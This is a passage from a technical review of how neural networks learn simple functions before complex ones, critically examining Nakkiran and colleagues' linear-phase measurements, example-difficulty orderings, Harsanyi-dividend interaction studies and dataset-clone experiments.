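Measures based on weights don't replace recovery, because a growing weight doesn't show what the network uses the input for. In x₁ + x₂x₃, growing weights on x₂ and x₃ point to the interaction, since neither input has a linear effect. But in x₁ + x₁x₂, the weight on x₁ grows for both terms, and one can separate them only by using the network's output.

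## Image classifiers compared with linear classifiers during training

An experimenter can't calculate recovery on photographs because the coefficients are unknown. In a 2019 study, Nakkiran and colleagues instead calculated, at each checkpoint, how much of the network's success a linear classifier could account for. The idea that networks start out nearly linear predates the study. According to the NeurIPS summary review, the paper formalized existing "folklore knowledge" that SGD favours approximately linear models.

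### Measuring shared success

Two classifiers with the same accuracy may be right on the same examples or on different ones. To tell these cases apart, Nakkiran and colleagues used mutual information. The mutual information between a prediction F and the label Y is

I(F;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|F),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and H(Y|F) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the prediction. With two equally common labels, a perfect classifier provides 1 bit and a classifier at chance provides 0. A classifier that is right 75% of the time provides only 0.19 bits.

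Now let L be the linear classifier's prediction. The conditional mutual information I(F;Y|L) is what F adds for someone who already knows L. The performance correlation is the difference between the two quantities:

μ(F;L) = I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|L).

If the network adds nothing to the linear classifier's prediction, μ equals I(F;Y), and the linear classifier accounts for all of the network's success. Dividing μ by I(F;Y) gives the share of that success the linear classifier explains. In the table below, each classifier is right on 75% of examples, so I(F;Y) is always 0.189 bits, and only the overlap of their errors varies.

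| Errors of the two classifiers | They disagree on | What F adds to L (bits) | μ (bits) | Explained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0% | 0 | 0.189 | 1.00 |
| Overlap only by chance | 37.5% | 0.143 | 0.046 | 0.24 |
| No overlap | 50% | 0.311 | −0.123 | −0.65 |

A reviewer of the paper by Nakkiran and colleagues asked whether the measure μ would look the same if the network first learned exactly those examples that the linear classifier gets wrong. It would not, since μ is negative in the last row, where the network is right on all of those examples. Whenever the two classifiers agree in that case, both are right, so together they provide more information than the sum of what each provides alone.

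When a network is a noisy copy of the linear classifier, all of its success comes from the linear part, and performance correlation gives it an explained share of 1. The plain mutual information between F and L is simpler, but Nakkiran and colleagues point out that it is low for such a network.

However, the measure ignores anything in the network's output that doesn't help predict the label. Suppose the label agrees with x₁ on a random 90% of examples, and the network predicts x₁ except when x₂ and x₃ are both +1, when it predicts −x₁. The linear classifier x₁ explains all of this network's success. But the network's prediction expands to ½x₁ − ½x₁x₂ − ½x₁x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃, so interactions make up three quarters of its variance. A high score therefore doesn't show that the network computes a mostly linear function.

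### The four tasks and the results

Nakkiran and colleagues used four tasks with two classes each:

- telling the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9 in the MNIST dataset;
- telling animals from objects in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes;
- telling the first five CIFAR-10 classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer) from the last five (dog, frog, horse, ship, truck);
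- predicting the sign of w·x + sin(w′·x), where x has 100 independent Gaussian inputs and the directions w and w′ are perpendicular.

The image network had four convolutional layers and two fully connected layers of 2,000 units. The sinusoid network was fully connected, with 256 units per layer. Each experiment used plain SGD, without weight decay or dropout (which can itself delay interactions), and was repeated ten times from random initial weights. The learning rate was kept fairly low to show the early phase in more detail.

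They claim that until the network performs about as well as the best linear classifier, some linear classifier explains almost all of the network's success. They also claim that the network later retains what it shares with this classifier, even if training continues until the network fits every training example.

To check whether the network and the linear classifier agreed only because both were often right, they replaced the linear classifier with a random one that carries the same information about the label. The random classifier gives the right label with a fixed probability and guesses otherwise, without looking at the image. The table shows the explained shares at the step where the network first matched the linear classifier.

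| Task | Best linear accuracy | Share explained by linear classifier | Share explained by random classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 87% | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, animals or objects | 75% | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10, first or last five | 58% | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Sinusoid | 80% | 0.74 | 0.27 |

The paper's main text gives the pair 0.80 and 0.31 for the harder CIFAR-10 split (first or last five), but its appendix lists them under animals or objects. The appendix is almost certainly right. If two classifiers are each right 58% of the time and their errors overlap only by chance, the expected share is about 0.03, so a random classifier couldn't reach 0.31 on the harder split. At 87% accuracy, the same calculation gives 0.52, the reported value for MNIST.

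A share of 0.80 is substantial. If both classifiers are right on 75% of images, it means they disagree on about 15% of them, compared with 37.5% by chance. But "almost all" is too strong for the end of the linear phase, when 20% to 26% of the network's information already came from something other than the linear classifier.

None of the four tasks isolates interactions, not even the sinusoid task, where the target is known. The target's second term is a wave along a single direction, so it is a curved main effect in coordinates aligned with w and w′. In those coordinates, the only interaction comes from taking the sign of the sum.

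Nakkiran and colleagues illustrated that the network's decision boundary can still be complex. They trained a small network on points that lay almost along a line, labeled by a linear rule with 10% label noise. Within a few hundred steps, the boundary curved strongly where there were no training points, although a linear classifier explained the predictions well where there was data.

### Does the network keep the linear classifier?

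In all four tasks, μ rose to about I(L;Y), the information the linear classifier's predictions carry about the labels, and stayed there. μ cannot exceed I(L;Y). If the network had lost what it shared with the linear classifier while fitting the remaining examples, μ would have fallen.

However, a very accurate network will be right on most of the images that any other classifier gets right. If a network is right 95% of the time, a random classifier is right 75% of the time, and their errors overlap only by chance, their performance correlation is already 80% of its maximum. A flat curve is therefore weak evidence of retention on tasks where the network eventually becomes very accurate. The harder CIFAR-10 split is more informative, because the network stayed below about 70% accuracy on new images. When the network is at 68%, a random classifier as accurate as the linear one would reach only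 about 13% of the maximum correlation.

Nakkiran and colleagues also proved that a classifier can fit noisy labels and still keep a simple rule. In their example, the first input agrees with the label on most examples, and each training example also has an input of its own, which a classifier can use to memorise the label. If SGD starts near the simple rule, the trained classifier fits every training label and still predicts new examples as well as the rule does. The proof uses a linear model, so it doesn't cover a network that learns interactions after linear effects.

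Retention also depends on the starting weights. In a two-dimensional example, Nakkiran and colleagues prepared two sets of weights, each 88% accurate on the training data. One came from 100 steps of ordinary SGD, and the other from fitting the training data together with extra, randomly labeled points. When training continued from the second set, the network fitted the training data, but its accuracy on new examples did not improve.

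### The easy-example objection

The comparison with a random classifier has two weaknesses as evidence for a linear phase.

One problem affects only the harder CIFAR-10 split. Many linear classifiers do about equally well on that task, so Nakkiran and colleagues trained theirs to reproduce the network's predictions at the end of the linear phase. They measured the agreement on test images, which rules out memorisation. But the random classifier wasn't fitted to the network's predictions, so the gap between 0.74 and 0.02 combines the effects of linearity and fitting. On the other three tasks, they trained the linear classifier on the true labels, so this problem doesn't arise.

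The other weakness, which affects every task, is that the random classifier is equally likely to be wrong on any image, whereas trained classifiers tend to fail on the same difficult ones. Suppose that every trained classifier gets the same easy 60% of images right and the same misleading 10% wrong, and guesses independently on the remaining 30%. Any two classifiers are then right 75% of the time and disagree on 15% of images. The explained share is 0.80, the same as for animals or objects, even though the two classifiers may use entirely different rules.

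In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) assume that two models agree more often than one would expect, and report that earlier experiments had confirmed this. Any trained model can therefore easily beat a random classifier.

Another experiment by Nakkiran and colleagues illustrates this. They trained an 18-layer network on the harder CIFAR-10 split, where it reached over 90% accuracy, and compared it with convolutional networks of two, four and six layers instead of a linear classifier. They trained these smaller networks to reproduce the large network's final predictions, and made each comparison at the training step where the large network performed as well as the smaller one.

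| Smaller network | Explained share | Share explained by random classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| 4 layers | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| 6 layers | 0.72 | 0.40 |

Nakkiran and colleagues offer these results as evidence that SGD goes on to learn functions of increasing complexity after the linear phase, though they note that the phases are less distinct for the four- and six-layer networks. Clearly non-linear classifiers can also explain far more than a random one, so beating the random classifier is not specific to linear models. Since each smaller network had its own comparison step, the experiment doesn't show whether a linear classifier would match the large network better than a non-linear one at the same checkpoint.

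A stricter comparison would use a non-linear classifier with the same accuracy as the linear one, trained on the same images. For example, if the linear classifier explains 0.80 of the network's success at 75% accuracy and a non-linear classifier explains 0.60, the difference of 0.20 is evidence of a specifically linear phase. If both explain 0.80, shared easy examples are enough to explain the result. The non-linear classifier must not be mostly linear, or it would match the network for the same reason the linear one does. In a related extension, *Do Neural Networks Generalize from Self-Averaging Sub-classifiers in the Same Way* (2023) keeps the performance correlation but replaces the linear classifier with a series of boosted classifiers of growing complexity.

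Hu and colleagues proved that networks and linear models make similar predictions early in training. Their proof compares the models' numerical outputs and doesn't depend on which examples are easy, so in this respect it is better support for a linear phase.

### Networks share an order of examples

Strong evidence supports the idea that some examples are reliably easy. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained 27 copies of the same network on ImageNet, with different initial weights and different random batches. For every image and epoch, they recorded the fraction of copies that classified the image correctly. After a few epochs, almost all copies were right on some images and almost all were wrong on the rest. As training continued, images moved from the misclassified group to the correctly classified one. If the copies had learned independently, the fractions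 would have clustered around the average accuracy.

They found the same pattern in many image datasets and in a set of programming questions. It also held when they trained copies of a network on separate parts of the training data and tested them on the same images. Across architectures, stronger networks first learned the examples that weaker networks learn, then others.

One possible explanation for this order is that typical examples are easy for any learner. To test that, Hacohen and colleagues examined AdaBoost, a boosting method that here combined weak linear classifiers. It learned the images in an order that correlated only weakly with the networks' order. This counts somewhat against the explanation, since the same images are not easy for every learner. But boosting concentrates on the examples it has misclassified so far, which may produce an unusual order, and the experiment did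 not measure how much the errors overlapped at equal accuracy.

The order also depends on the data. Hacohen and colleagues constructed image datasets that networks learned successfully but in a different order in each run. The shared order also disappeared when they randomly shuffled the labels.

*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) argues that examples are easy when they have a lot in common with others. If many examples push the weights in the same direction, their gradients add up, and the network learns all of them quickly. A network trained on hard ImageNet examples classified 17% of easy ones correctly, compared with 71% for a network trained on other easy examples. In this account, an example's difficulty isn't fixed, because specially constructed initial weights can make easy examples hard. Gradient descent on a linear classifier also adds up gradients, so the network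 and the linear classifier could learn the same examples early for this reason alone.

*Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) measures an example's difficulty by the number of layers after which the network's final prediction is effectively settled. Examples that look harder to people need more layers, and the measure is consistent across architectures and random seeds. The paper also reports that networks learn easy examples first during training.

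The nearest thing to an independent replication is *Do Deep Neural Networks Learn Shallow Learnable Examples First?* (Mangalam and Prabhu, 2019), which appeared in the same year as the original study. Mangalam and Prabhu compared deep networks during training with fully trained shallow models. The deep networks first learned the examples that the shallow models classified correctly, and learned harder ones later. According to Refinetti and colleagues, these experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Because Mangalam and Prabhu grouped examples rather than functions, their result fits the explanation that networks learn easy examples first as well as the explanation that they learn linear functions first. In every dataset, they also found some examples that the shallow models learned and the deep networks did not.

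*New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) reports that imperceptibly small changes to the weights have a large effect early in training and little effect later. This supports a division into two phases but doesn't show that the early phase is linear, because a network could be sensitive early on whether or not its function was linear.

### A constant before the linear phase

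Networks often go through an even earlier stage in which they ignore their inputs. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) studied the optimal constant solution in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*. This solution is the output that gives the lowest average loss when it is the same for every example. With squared error and labels coded as 0 and 1, that output is the frequency of each label. In the functional ANOVA formula, it is the constant f₀.

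Fixed-kernel theory predicts this stage when the output has a bias term. Changing the bias shifts the output by the same amount on every input, so the bias adds 1 to the kernel for every pair of inputs. In the earlier example with 100 inputs, the constant then has an eigenvalue of about 1 and a half-time of about 0.7, compared with a half-time of 69 for a linear effect.

Rubruck and colleagues also worked out mathematically how linear networks learn when the first layer has a bias, which acts like an extra input that equals 1 on every example. They proved that, under certain symmetry conditions on the data, this constant has the strongest input-output correlation, so the network learns it fastest. This holds even if the bias starts at zero, because the result depends on how easily the bias can change.

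Rubruck and colleagues then trained convolutional networks on eight classes of MNIST digits. Each class had several labels, arranged in a hierarchy from broad to specific. The outputs at first moved towards the average labels in the same way for every image, and only later began to differ between images. They report similar results with CIFAR-10 and a dataset of faces, with tasks that have no hierarchy, and with other loss functions.

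People showed a similar pattern when they learned the same hierarchy over three days, with planets as inputs and plants as labels. Early on, they too often assigned the broadest labels to planets that did not have them, and so did a second group of participants. Linear networks without bias terms learned the task without the constant stage, so the error is not inevitable in this task. The comparison with people is only qualitative, and Rubruck and colleagues could not determine what causes the pattern in them.

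The data can produce the constant stage even in networks without bias terms. Convolutional networks without them still went through this stage on ordinary MNIST images, because digits of different classes overlap and their common pattern works like a constant input. The stage disappeared when Rubruck and colleagues placed each class in its own region of a larger image, which removed the correlations between classes.

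A stage in which the network makes the same prediction for every example does not affect the performance correlation of Nakkiran and colleagues, because a constant prediction carries no information about the label. But such a stage can make accuracy and simple agreement misleading. If 90% of examples have the same label, a network that always predicts that label is 90% accurate and agrees with a good linear classifier on most examples, although it has not yet learned any linear effects.

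## Interactions measured by masking parts of the input

To find which parts of an input a network combines, Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University hides, or masks, some of the parts and records the network's output. For a single image or sentence, the researchers choose about ten parts, such as image patches or words. They mask a part by replacing it with a fixed baseline, such as zero or a special token, and record the output with every possible subset of the parts visible. Ten parts have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets. The method doesn't require a known target, so it works on real photographs and text.

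### Contributions from alternating sums

Let v(T) be the output when only the parts in T are visible. The Harsanyi dividend of a subset S, a quantity from game theory, is what S contributes beyond the contributions of all the smaller subsets inside it:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), summed over every subset T of S,

where |S| is the number of parts in S. For a single part this is v(1) − v(∅), the change when that part alone becomes visible. For a pair it is v(1,2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(∅). The order of a dividend is |S|, so the group also counts the effect of a single part as an interaction, of order one.

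Here are the dividends of AND and OR, where an input is 1 if visible and 0 if masked.

| Function | v(∅) | v(1) | v(2) | v(1,2) | I(1) | I(2) | I(1,2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

By this measure, AND is purely a pairwise interaction, although linear effects account for two thirds of its variance in functional ANOVA. The two results differ because dividends compare the input with a fully masked one, while ANOVA compares it with the average input. A network that learned the linear part of AND first would compute ½z₁ + ½z₂ − ¼, which has two first-order dividends of ½. Both would fall to zero once the network had learned the interaction, even though it had not unlearned anything.

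The OR of two inputs has three nonzero dividends, so the group adds a second kind of term, an OR interaction, which contributes whenever at least one part of its subset is visible. OR then needs only one second-order term. The group searches for the split of the output between AND terms and OR terms that minimizes the sum of the terms' absolute sizes.

This search doesn't always determine the order of an interaction. If each of two parts adds 1 to the output, the output is described exactly by two first-order terms of size 1, or by one AND and one OR of the pair, because AND plus OR equals z₁ + z₂. Both descriptions have the minimum total size of 2, so the same additive function can count as first-order or second-order.

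In *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that many researchers doubt whether explanations built after training reflect what a network does. They reply that their terms reproduce the network's output on every masked version of the input. This is weak evidence, because the formula can reproduce any 1,024 numbers, even random ones.

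The more informative finding is that a few terms are enough to predict a model's outputs. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, the average number of large terms per input ranged from about 10 to 79 across the models tested, out of roughly 2,000 possible terms for most models. The 100 largest terms predicted the outputs on masked inputs almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), which would not be possible if the outputs were random.

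### Two phases of training

In *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) applied the method throughout training. They trained convolutional networks (LeNet, AlexNet and several versions of VGG) on four image datasets, from handwritten digits to photographs of birds. They also trained two sizes of the transformer BERT on sentences from film reviews, and the network DGCNN on three-dimensional shapes.

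They report the same pattern in all of these networks. Before training, medium-order interactions dominate. In the first phase of training, medium- and high-order interactions weaken and low-order ones grow, until almost all that remain are low-order. In the second phase, the network adds interactions of gradually increasing order.

Zhang and colleagues link the second phase to overfitting because the gap between test loss and training loss grows during it. But they defined the boundary between the phases as the epoch when this gap starts to grow, so the two coincide partly by definition. Their empirical finding is that most networks had interactions of only the lowest orders just before that epoch. Test accuracy also kept rising in the second phase, so at least some of what the networks learned then was useful.

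In a separate experiment, 0.17% of the training images were given wrong labels. The networks used interactions of much higher order on these images than on correctly labeled ones. A network can fit a wrong label only by memorising it, so this result links high-order interactions to memorisation, but it doesn't show that high-order interactions are usually memorised.

Ren and colleagues repeated the measurements on a similar set of networks, with 50 test inputs for each. To make overfitting more visible, they randomly reset the labels of 1% of the training images in two datasets and 5% in a third. This label noise may have strengthened the late growth of high-order interactions on those datasets, but the pattern also appeared on datasets without it. They used the log-odds of the correct class as the output, so a change in confidence alone could not create interactions.

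However, their plots show the relative strength of each order, not how much of each order's effects the network has learned. At each checkpoint, they divided the strength of every order by the average strength across orders. Suppose first-order effects add up to 1 before training and fifth-order effects to 9. If training raises the first-order total to 81 without changing the fifth-order effects, the fifth-order share still falls from 90% to 10%.

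They also ignored every effect smaller than 3% of the average difference between the fully visible and fully masked outputs. As that difference grows during training, small effects can drop out of the count without changing. Zhang and colleagues defined strength without dividing by the average and still described a fall in medium and high orders. Training therefore probably weakens some of these effects, but the rising threshold could account for part of the fall.

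### Complex interactions before training

An untrained network has mostly medium-order interactions, largely because there are more subsets of medium size. Ten parts form 10 subsets of size one, 45 of size two, 252 of size five and 1 of size ten. Zhang and colleagues prove that if every dividend is random noise of the same typical size, the total strength at each order is proportional to the number of subsets. With ten parts, orders four to six would then account for two thirds of the total, and order one for 1%.

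Noise in the outputs shifts the measured interactions further towards high orders. A dividend of order k adds and subtracts 2ᵏ outputs, so independent errors accumulate. Errors of 0.01 in the outputs give an error of 0.02 in the dividend of a pair and 0.32 in the dividend of all ten parts. To reduce this problem, Ren and colleagues let the search remove small amounts of noise from each output before it calculates the terms.

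In the first phase, therefore, the network is partly removing random interactions that were present before training. The evidence that it learns simple functions before complex ones is that low-order interactions grow first and higher-order ones later. The earlier fall in medium- and high-order interactions isn't evidence for this, because the network hadn't learned those interactions. The recovery formula avoids this confusion by subtracting each component's starting value.

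The starting point also depends on the network. A nearly linear network, such as a tanh network with tiny weights, would begin with mostly first-order effects, so training would have few complex interactions to remove.

### The proof and its assumptions

Ren and colleagues later gave a mathematical account of the two phases. It has four steps.

1. Write the network's output on each masked input as a weighted sum of triggers. The trigger for a subset is 1 if all its parts are visible and 0 otherwise, and its weight is the dividend.
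2. Treat training as a regression, in which the weights move towards those of the finished network and the error is an average over all masked versions of the input.
3. Add independent noise to each trigger, with a variance of 2ᵏσ² for a subset of k parts, and find the weights that minimize the average error despite the noise.
4. Assume that σ² shrinks as training proceeds.

The result resembles ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients towards zero, but here the shrinkage is stronger for higher orders. The simplest case is a regression with one interaction of order k. Its trigger is on in 1/2ᵏ of masked inputs, and the noise has variance 2ᵏσ². The best weight is then 1/(1 + 4ᵏσ²) of the final weight, which gives the following fractions.

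| Noise σ² | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 6% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 96% | 86% | 61% | 9% |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 91% |

Low-order interactions approach their final values first as the noise falls. Ren and colleagues state that, for the full regression with all subsets, the advantage of low-order interactions shrinks steadily as σ² falls. They support this with calculations for inputs with 6 to 14 parts rather than a general proof.

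The order of learning comes from the assumptions about noise and masking; gradient descent, the learning rate and the architecture don't appear in the argument. The regression averages over masked inputs, whereas ordinary training uses complete inputs, in which every trigger is on. The account of the first phase is only an informal argument that random initial interactions give way to the weights that are best under heavy noise.

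The predicted distributions of interaction strength matched the measured ones well, but this was an easy test because Ren and colleagues took the weights from the finished network and chose the value of σ² that gave the best match at each checkpoint. The comparison shows that one adjustable number can describe much of the change in the second phase. It does not predict when any interaction will appear, and Ren and colleagues say the relation between σ² and training time is still unclear.

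### Which orders carry over to new data

If high-order interactions mostly reflect overfitting, they should be less consistent between training and test data. Zhang and colleagues averaged each interaction over training images and over test images, and found that the two sets of averages were less similar at higher orders. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern for four combinations of network and dataset, including one with text. Sampling noise could explain part of the drop in similarity, since high-order dividends are noisier and their averages would differ more by chance.

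The 2026 study of symbolic patterns gives the most direct figures. It split the training images of Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, into two halves and trained a VGG-16 network on each. An interaction counted as generalizable if it was large in both networks on the same image and changed the output in the same direction. More than 70% of the first-order effect was generalizable, compared with about 33% of the sixth-order effect. Across all orders, 43% of the effect that favoured the correct class was generalizable, compared with 32% of the effect that opposed it.

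After 8 of 256 epochs, first- and second-order interactions already dominated this network, which supports the claim that it learned low orders early. But a third of the sixth-order effect carried over between networks, which is a substantial amount. Ten patches form 210 subsets of six, so two networks that each picked a few at random would rarely pick the same ones. Some complex interactions therefore seem to be real features of the task that the network learns late.

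Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, proposed a refinement in which generalizable interactions weaken steadily as the order rises, while non-generalizable ones are strongest at medium orders and weak at low and high orders. To test this, they added random noise to the weights of trained networks and, separately, altered images slightly to mislead the networks. In both cases the new interactions were mostly of medium order.

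Random noise would produce that shape because there are more medium-sized subsets than small or large ones. The test is therefore weak evidence about the interactions a network learns when it overfits. Cheng and colleagues also looked at the interactions that appeared during actual overfitting and found the same shape, which is better evidence. They caution that the pattern is only a general trend and can't be used to predict whether a particular interaction will generalize.

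Averages over images can also hide which images contribute to the second phase. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues found that complex interactions emerged late for only some training images, while the network continued to rely on simple interactions for the rest. The affected images were usually completely different between networks whose early layers had different random weights, even with the same architecture and training data. An interaction that the task requires should not depend on the random seed in this way, so much of the late growth in their experiments looks like memorisation.

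### The interaction bottleneck

*The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, from December 2025, seems to contradict the two-phase result. It reports that networks have strong low-order and high-order interactions but weak medium-order ones. This U-shaped pattern appeared by epoch 10 and lasted until the end of training. The study covers convolutional networks, transformers for images and text, and networks for 3D shapes and tabular data.

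Here, "order" means something else. The study always measures the interaction of two parts, i and j, while a set S of other parts is visible:

v(S, i, j) − v(S, i) − v(S, j) + v(S).

It then averages this over all sets S of the same size m, and calls m the order. A "high-order" interaction is therefore measured between two parts with most of the input visible, and may involve only those two parts. The difference between the order and the number of interacting parts is clear for AND functions of ten parts.

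| Function | Order of its dividend | Parts 1 and 2 with no others visible | With 4 others visible | With all 8 others visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND of parts 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND of parts 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| AND of all ten parts | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

By the bottleneck study's measure, the simple pair in the top row is equally strong at every order. A network that has learned only pairs could therefore show strong "high-order" interactions early in training, so the study can't show whether networks learn pairs before interactions among many parts.

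The paper uses averaging to explain why the learning signal is weak for sets of middling size. With ten parts, each pair has one set S of size 0, 70 of size 4 and one of size 8. The theorem assumes that the gradients for a pair's interaction average to zero across these sets, so they largely cancel when there are many sets. The learning signal is then proportional to (n − m − 1)/√C, where n is the number of parts and C is the number of sets of size m. For ten parts, this gives 9 at m = 0, 0.6 at m = 4 and 1 at m = 8.

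The measured interactions are averages over the same sets, so effects of opposite sign can cancel here too. Weak interactions in the middle of the curve may mean that a pair's effect changes sign from one context to another, rather than that the network lacks interactions there. To match the theoretical curve to real networks, the researchers also replaced n with a much smaller effective number of parts.

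The study does give experimental evidence that context size affects generalization. The researchers added terms to the loss that penalized interactions in either large or small contexts. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the gap between test and training loss was 0.38 with the penalty on large contexts, 0.58 with ordinary training and 0.76 with the penalty on small contexts. The network penalized for large contexts also fitted its training data less closely, and the study reports similar final test accuracies.

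### How masking affects the result

A photograph with blank patches is unlike anything in the training data, so a network's output on it may be arbitrary. This can change the measured interaction order even when the network is correct on every real input. For example, the ReLU unit max(0, z₁ + z₂ − 1) computes AND. For the input (1, 1), it has only a pair dividend when the baseline is 0. When the baseline is the average input, ½, the unit outputs 0 with both inputs masked, ½ with one visible and 1 with both visible. The first-order dividends are ½ each, and the interaction is zero.

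The product z₁z₂ agrees with this unit on all four real inputs. With a baseline of ½, however, the product's three dividends are all ¼, which matches the terms of AND's Walsh expansion. The ReLU unit's dividends don't match them, because the two functions differ on inputs that never occur in the data. The studies use several baselines, including zero for hidden image features and a special mask token for text. A change in measured order across checkpoints could therefore come from a change in how the network treats blank patches.

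The measured order of an interaction also depends on which parts are masked. Ren and colleagues divided images into 64 patches, picked ten from the central region and left the other 54 visible. If the network combines one of the ten with a patch that is always visible, this counts as a first-order effect. On CIFAR-10, each patch covers about 4 × 4 pixels in three colours, or 48 numbers, and any interaction among these numbers within a patch also counts as first-order. Ren and colleagues also applied the masks to features after the network's first or second layer, when neighbouring pixels had already been combined.

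A network with only first-order effects may therefore be far from linear in its pixels. The two-phase result concerns how many patches or words a network combines, so it can't show whether the network learns linear effects before curved main effects or before interactions between neighbouring pixels.

Quanshi Zhang is an author of all six studies, and the five that use Harsanyi dividends follow mostly the same procedure. It is useful that their results agree across many architectures and datasets, but any bias from masking would affect all of them. The experiment by Gorji and colleagues is a better check on the basic claim because it used ten binary variables, and every combination of their values was a valid input. The networks in that experiment also learned low-degree terms earlier on average, which suggests that masking alone doesn't create the pattern.

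## Tests with data reduced to simple statistics

Other experiments change a whole dataset rather than one input at a time, as masking does. Researchers build a clone of the dataset that keeps simple statistics such as averages but is otherwise as random as possible. If a network performs equally well with the clone and the real data up to some checkpoint, it has probably not yet used anything the clone lacks.

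These experiments test whether networks use low-order statistics of their inputs before higher-order ones. Refinetti and colleagues call this tendency the distributional simplicity bias.

### From statistics to functions

Suppose the inputs in each of two classes follow a normal distribution. If the classes have different means, μ₊ and μ₋, but the same covariance matrix Σ, the log-odds of the classes are

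x·Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) + constant,

which is linear in the inputs. If the covariances differ too, the log-odds also contain squares and products of pairs. For example, let x₁ and x₂ have mean zero and variance 1 in both classes, with a correlation of 0.5 in one class and −0.5 in the other. The log-odds are then (4/3)x₁x₂, a pure pairwise interaction. If the classes differ only in the variance of x₁, the log-odds depend on x₁² instead, which is a curved main effect. A class difference in covariance can therefore call for either.

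A network can also use covariances without multiplying inputs together. Suppose the classes differ only in the mean of x₁, and x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.5 within both classes. The best rule is a threshold on x₁ − 0.5x₂. The mean of x₂ is the same in both classes, but subtracting half of x₂ cancels some of the noise in x₁. The perceptron that Refinetti and colleagues analysed uses covariances this way in its second stage.

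A network that succeeds on a clone that keeps only the means may still be nonlinear. The majority vote of three inputs, for example, classifies such data well but contains a third-order interaction. The clones show which statistics a network's performance depends on, but they provide only indirect evidence about the components of its function.

### Training on clones of CIFAR-10

Refinetti and colleagues trained networks on clones of CIFAR-10 and tested them on the real images. For one clone, they fitted a normal distribution to each class, which preserves only the class means and covariances. They made two more realistic clones with generative models, one using a Wasserstein GAN for each class and the other using a diffusion model. The networks trained on the clones started from the same weights as a network trained on the real images. The table shows how long their accuracy matched that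 network's for ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network.

| Clone used for training | Steps with the same accuracy as training on real images |
|---|---|
| Normal distributions | about 50 |
| Wasserstein GANs | about 1,000 |
| Diffusion model | about 2,000 |

With 128 images per step, 50 steps cover about an eighth of the training set and 2,000 steps cover it five times. Refinetti and colleagues found a similar sequence in a network with one hidden layer, two other convolutional networks and a vision transformer.

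Refinetti and colleagues also tested whether the random initial weights cause this learning order. A hidden unit with random weights adds up many pixels, and such sums are close to normally distributed whatever the image, so the network might at first be unable to detect anything beyond means and covariances. They repeated the experiment with a ResNet18 already trained on ImageNet, whose weights were large and strongly correlated. It learned faster but in the same order.

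The clones add statistics exactly one order at a time only up to the covariances. Any distribution with third-order structure of its own must also have structure at some higher order, so the two generated clones differ in realism rather than in a known order of statistics.

The 50 steps also don't mark the end of a linear phase. The normal clone keeps the differences in covariance between classes, so a network could learn products of pixel pairs from it. And two networks with equal accuracy may classify different images correctly, which is why Nakkiran and colleagues used mutual information.

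### Testing on altered images

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the design by training networks on real images and testing each checkpoint on artificial ones. This is closer to measuring recovery because it tests the same network throughout training.

They made two kinds of test images. For the first kind, they edited real images of one class so that their simple statistics matched those of another class, then checked whether the network assigned them to that class. A first-order edit replaces each pixel value with the value of the same rank in the other class. A dog edited to match goldfish is still clearly a dog, but its fur looks reddish. A second-order edit matches the means and covariances while changing each image as little as possible.

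For the second kind, they generated images that were random apart from the chosen statistics. In the first-order version, they drew every pixel independently from its distribution within the class. The ideal log-odds for such images are a sum of one function per pixel, so classifying them requires only main effects. Those main effects can be curved because the images keep each pixel's full distribution, not just its mean. The experiment therefore tests main effects against interactions, rather than linear effects against all nonlinear ones.

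Belrose and colleagues trained five sizes each of two modern architectures, the convolutional ConvNeXt V2 and the transformer Swin V2, for 65,536 steps. They used CIFAR-10, two simpler sets of small images (MNIST and Fashion MNIST), photographs of house numbers (SVHN), and a new set of 200,000 larger photographs.

On CIFAR-10, between about step 16 and step 4,096, all the models assigned images with first-order edits to the new class more often than the 10% expected by chance. The rate peaked around step 512. ConvNeXt assigned over 40% of images with second-order edits to the new class around step 1,024. On the randomly generated images, accuracy also peaked earlier, and at a lower level, for first-order statistics than for second-order ones. Some early checkpoints classified images with independent pixels more accurately than real ones. Model size made little difference.

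This is good evidence that single-pixel statistics influence these networks before pairwise statistics do. The step numbers depend on the training recipe. The learning rate rose gradually over the first 2,000 steps, so both peaks occurred before it reached its full value. Belrose and colleagues also tested RegNet-Y, another convolutional network, using SGD with momentum and without this warm-up, to check whether the results depended on the optimizer or the schedule.

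The house numbers were an exception, as no model ever exceeded chance on the first-order images. This is possibly because fonts, colours and backgrounds vary so much that single pixels carry little information about the digit. If so, the data had no useful main effects for a network to learn in an early stage.

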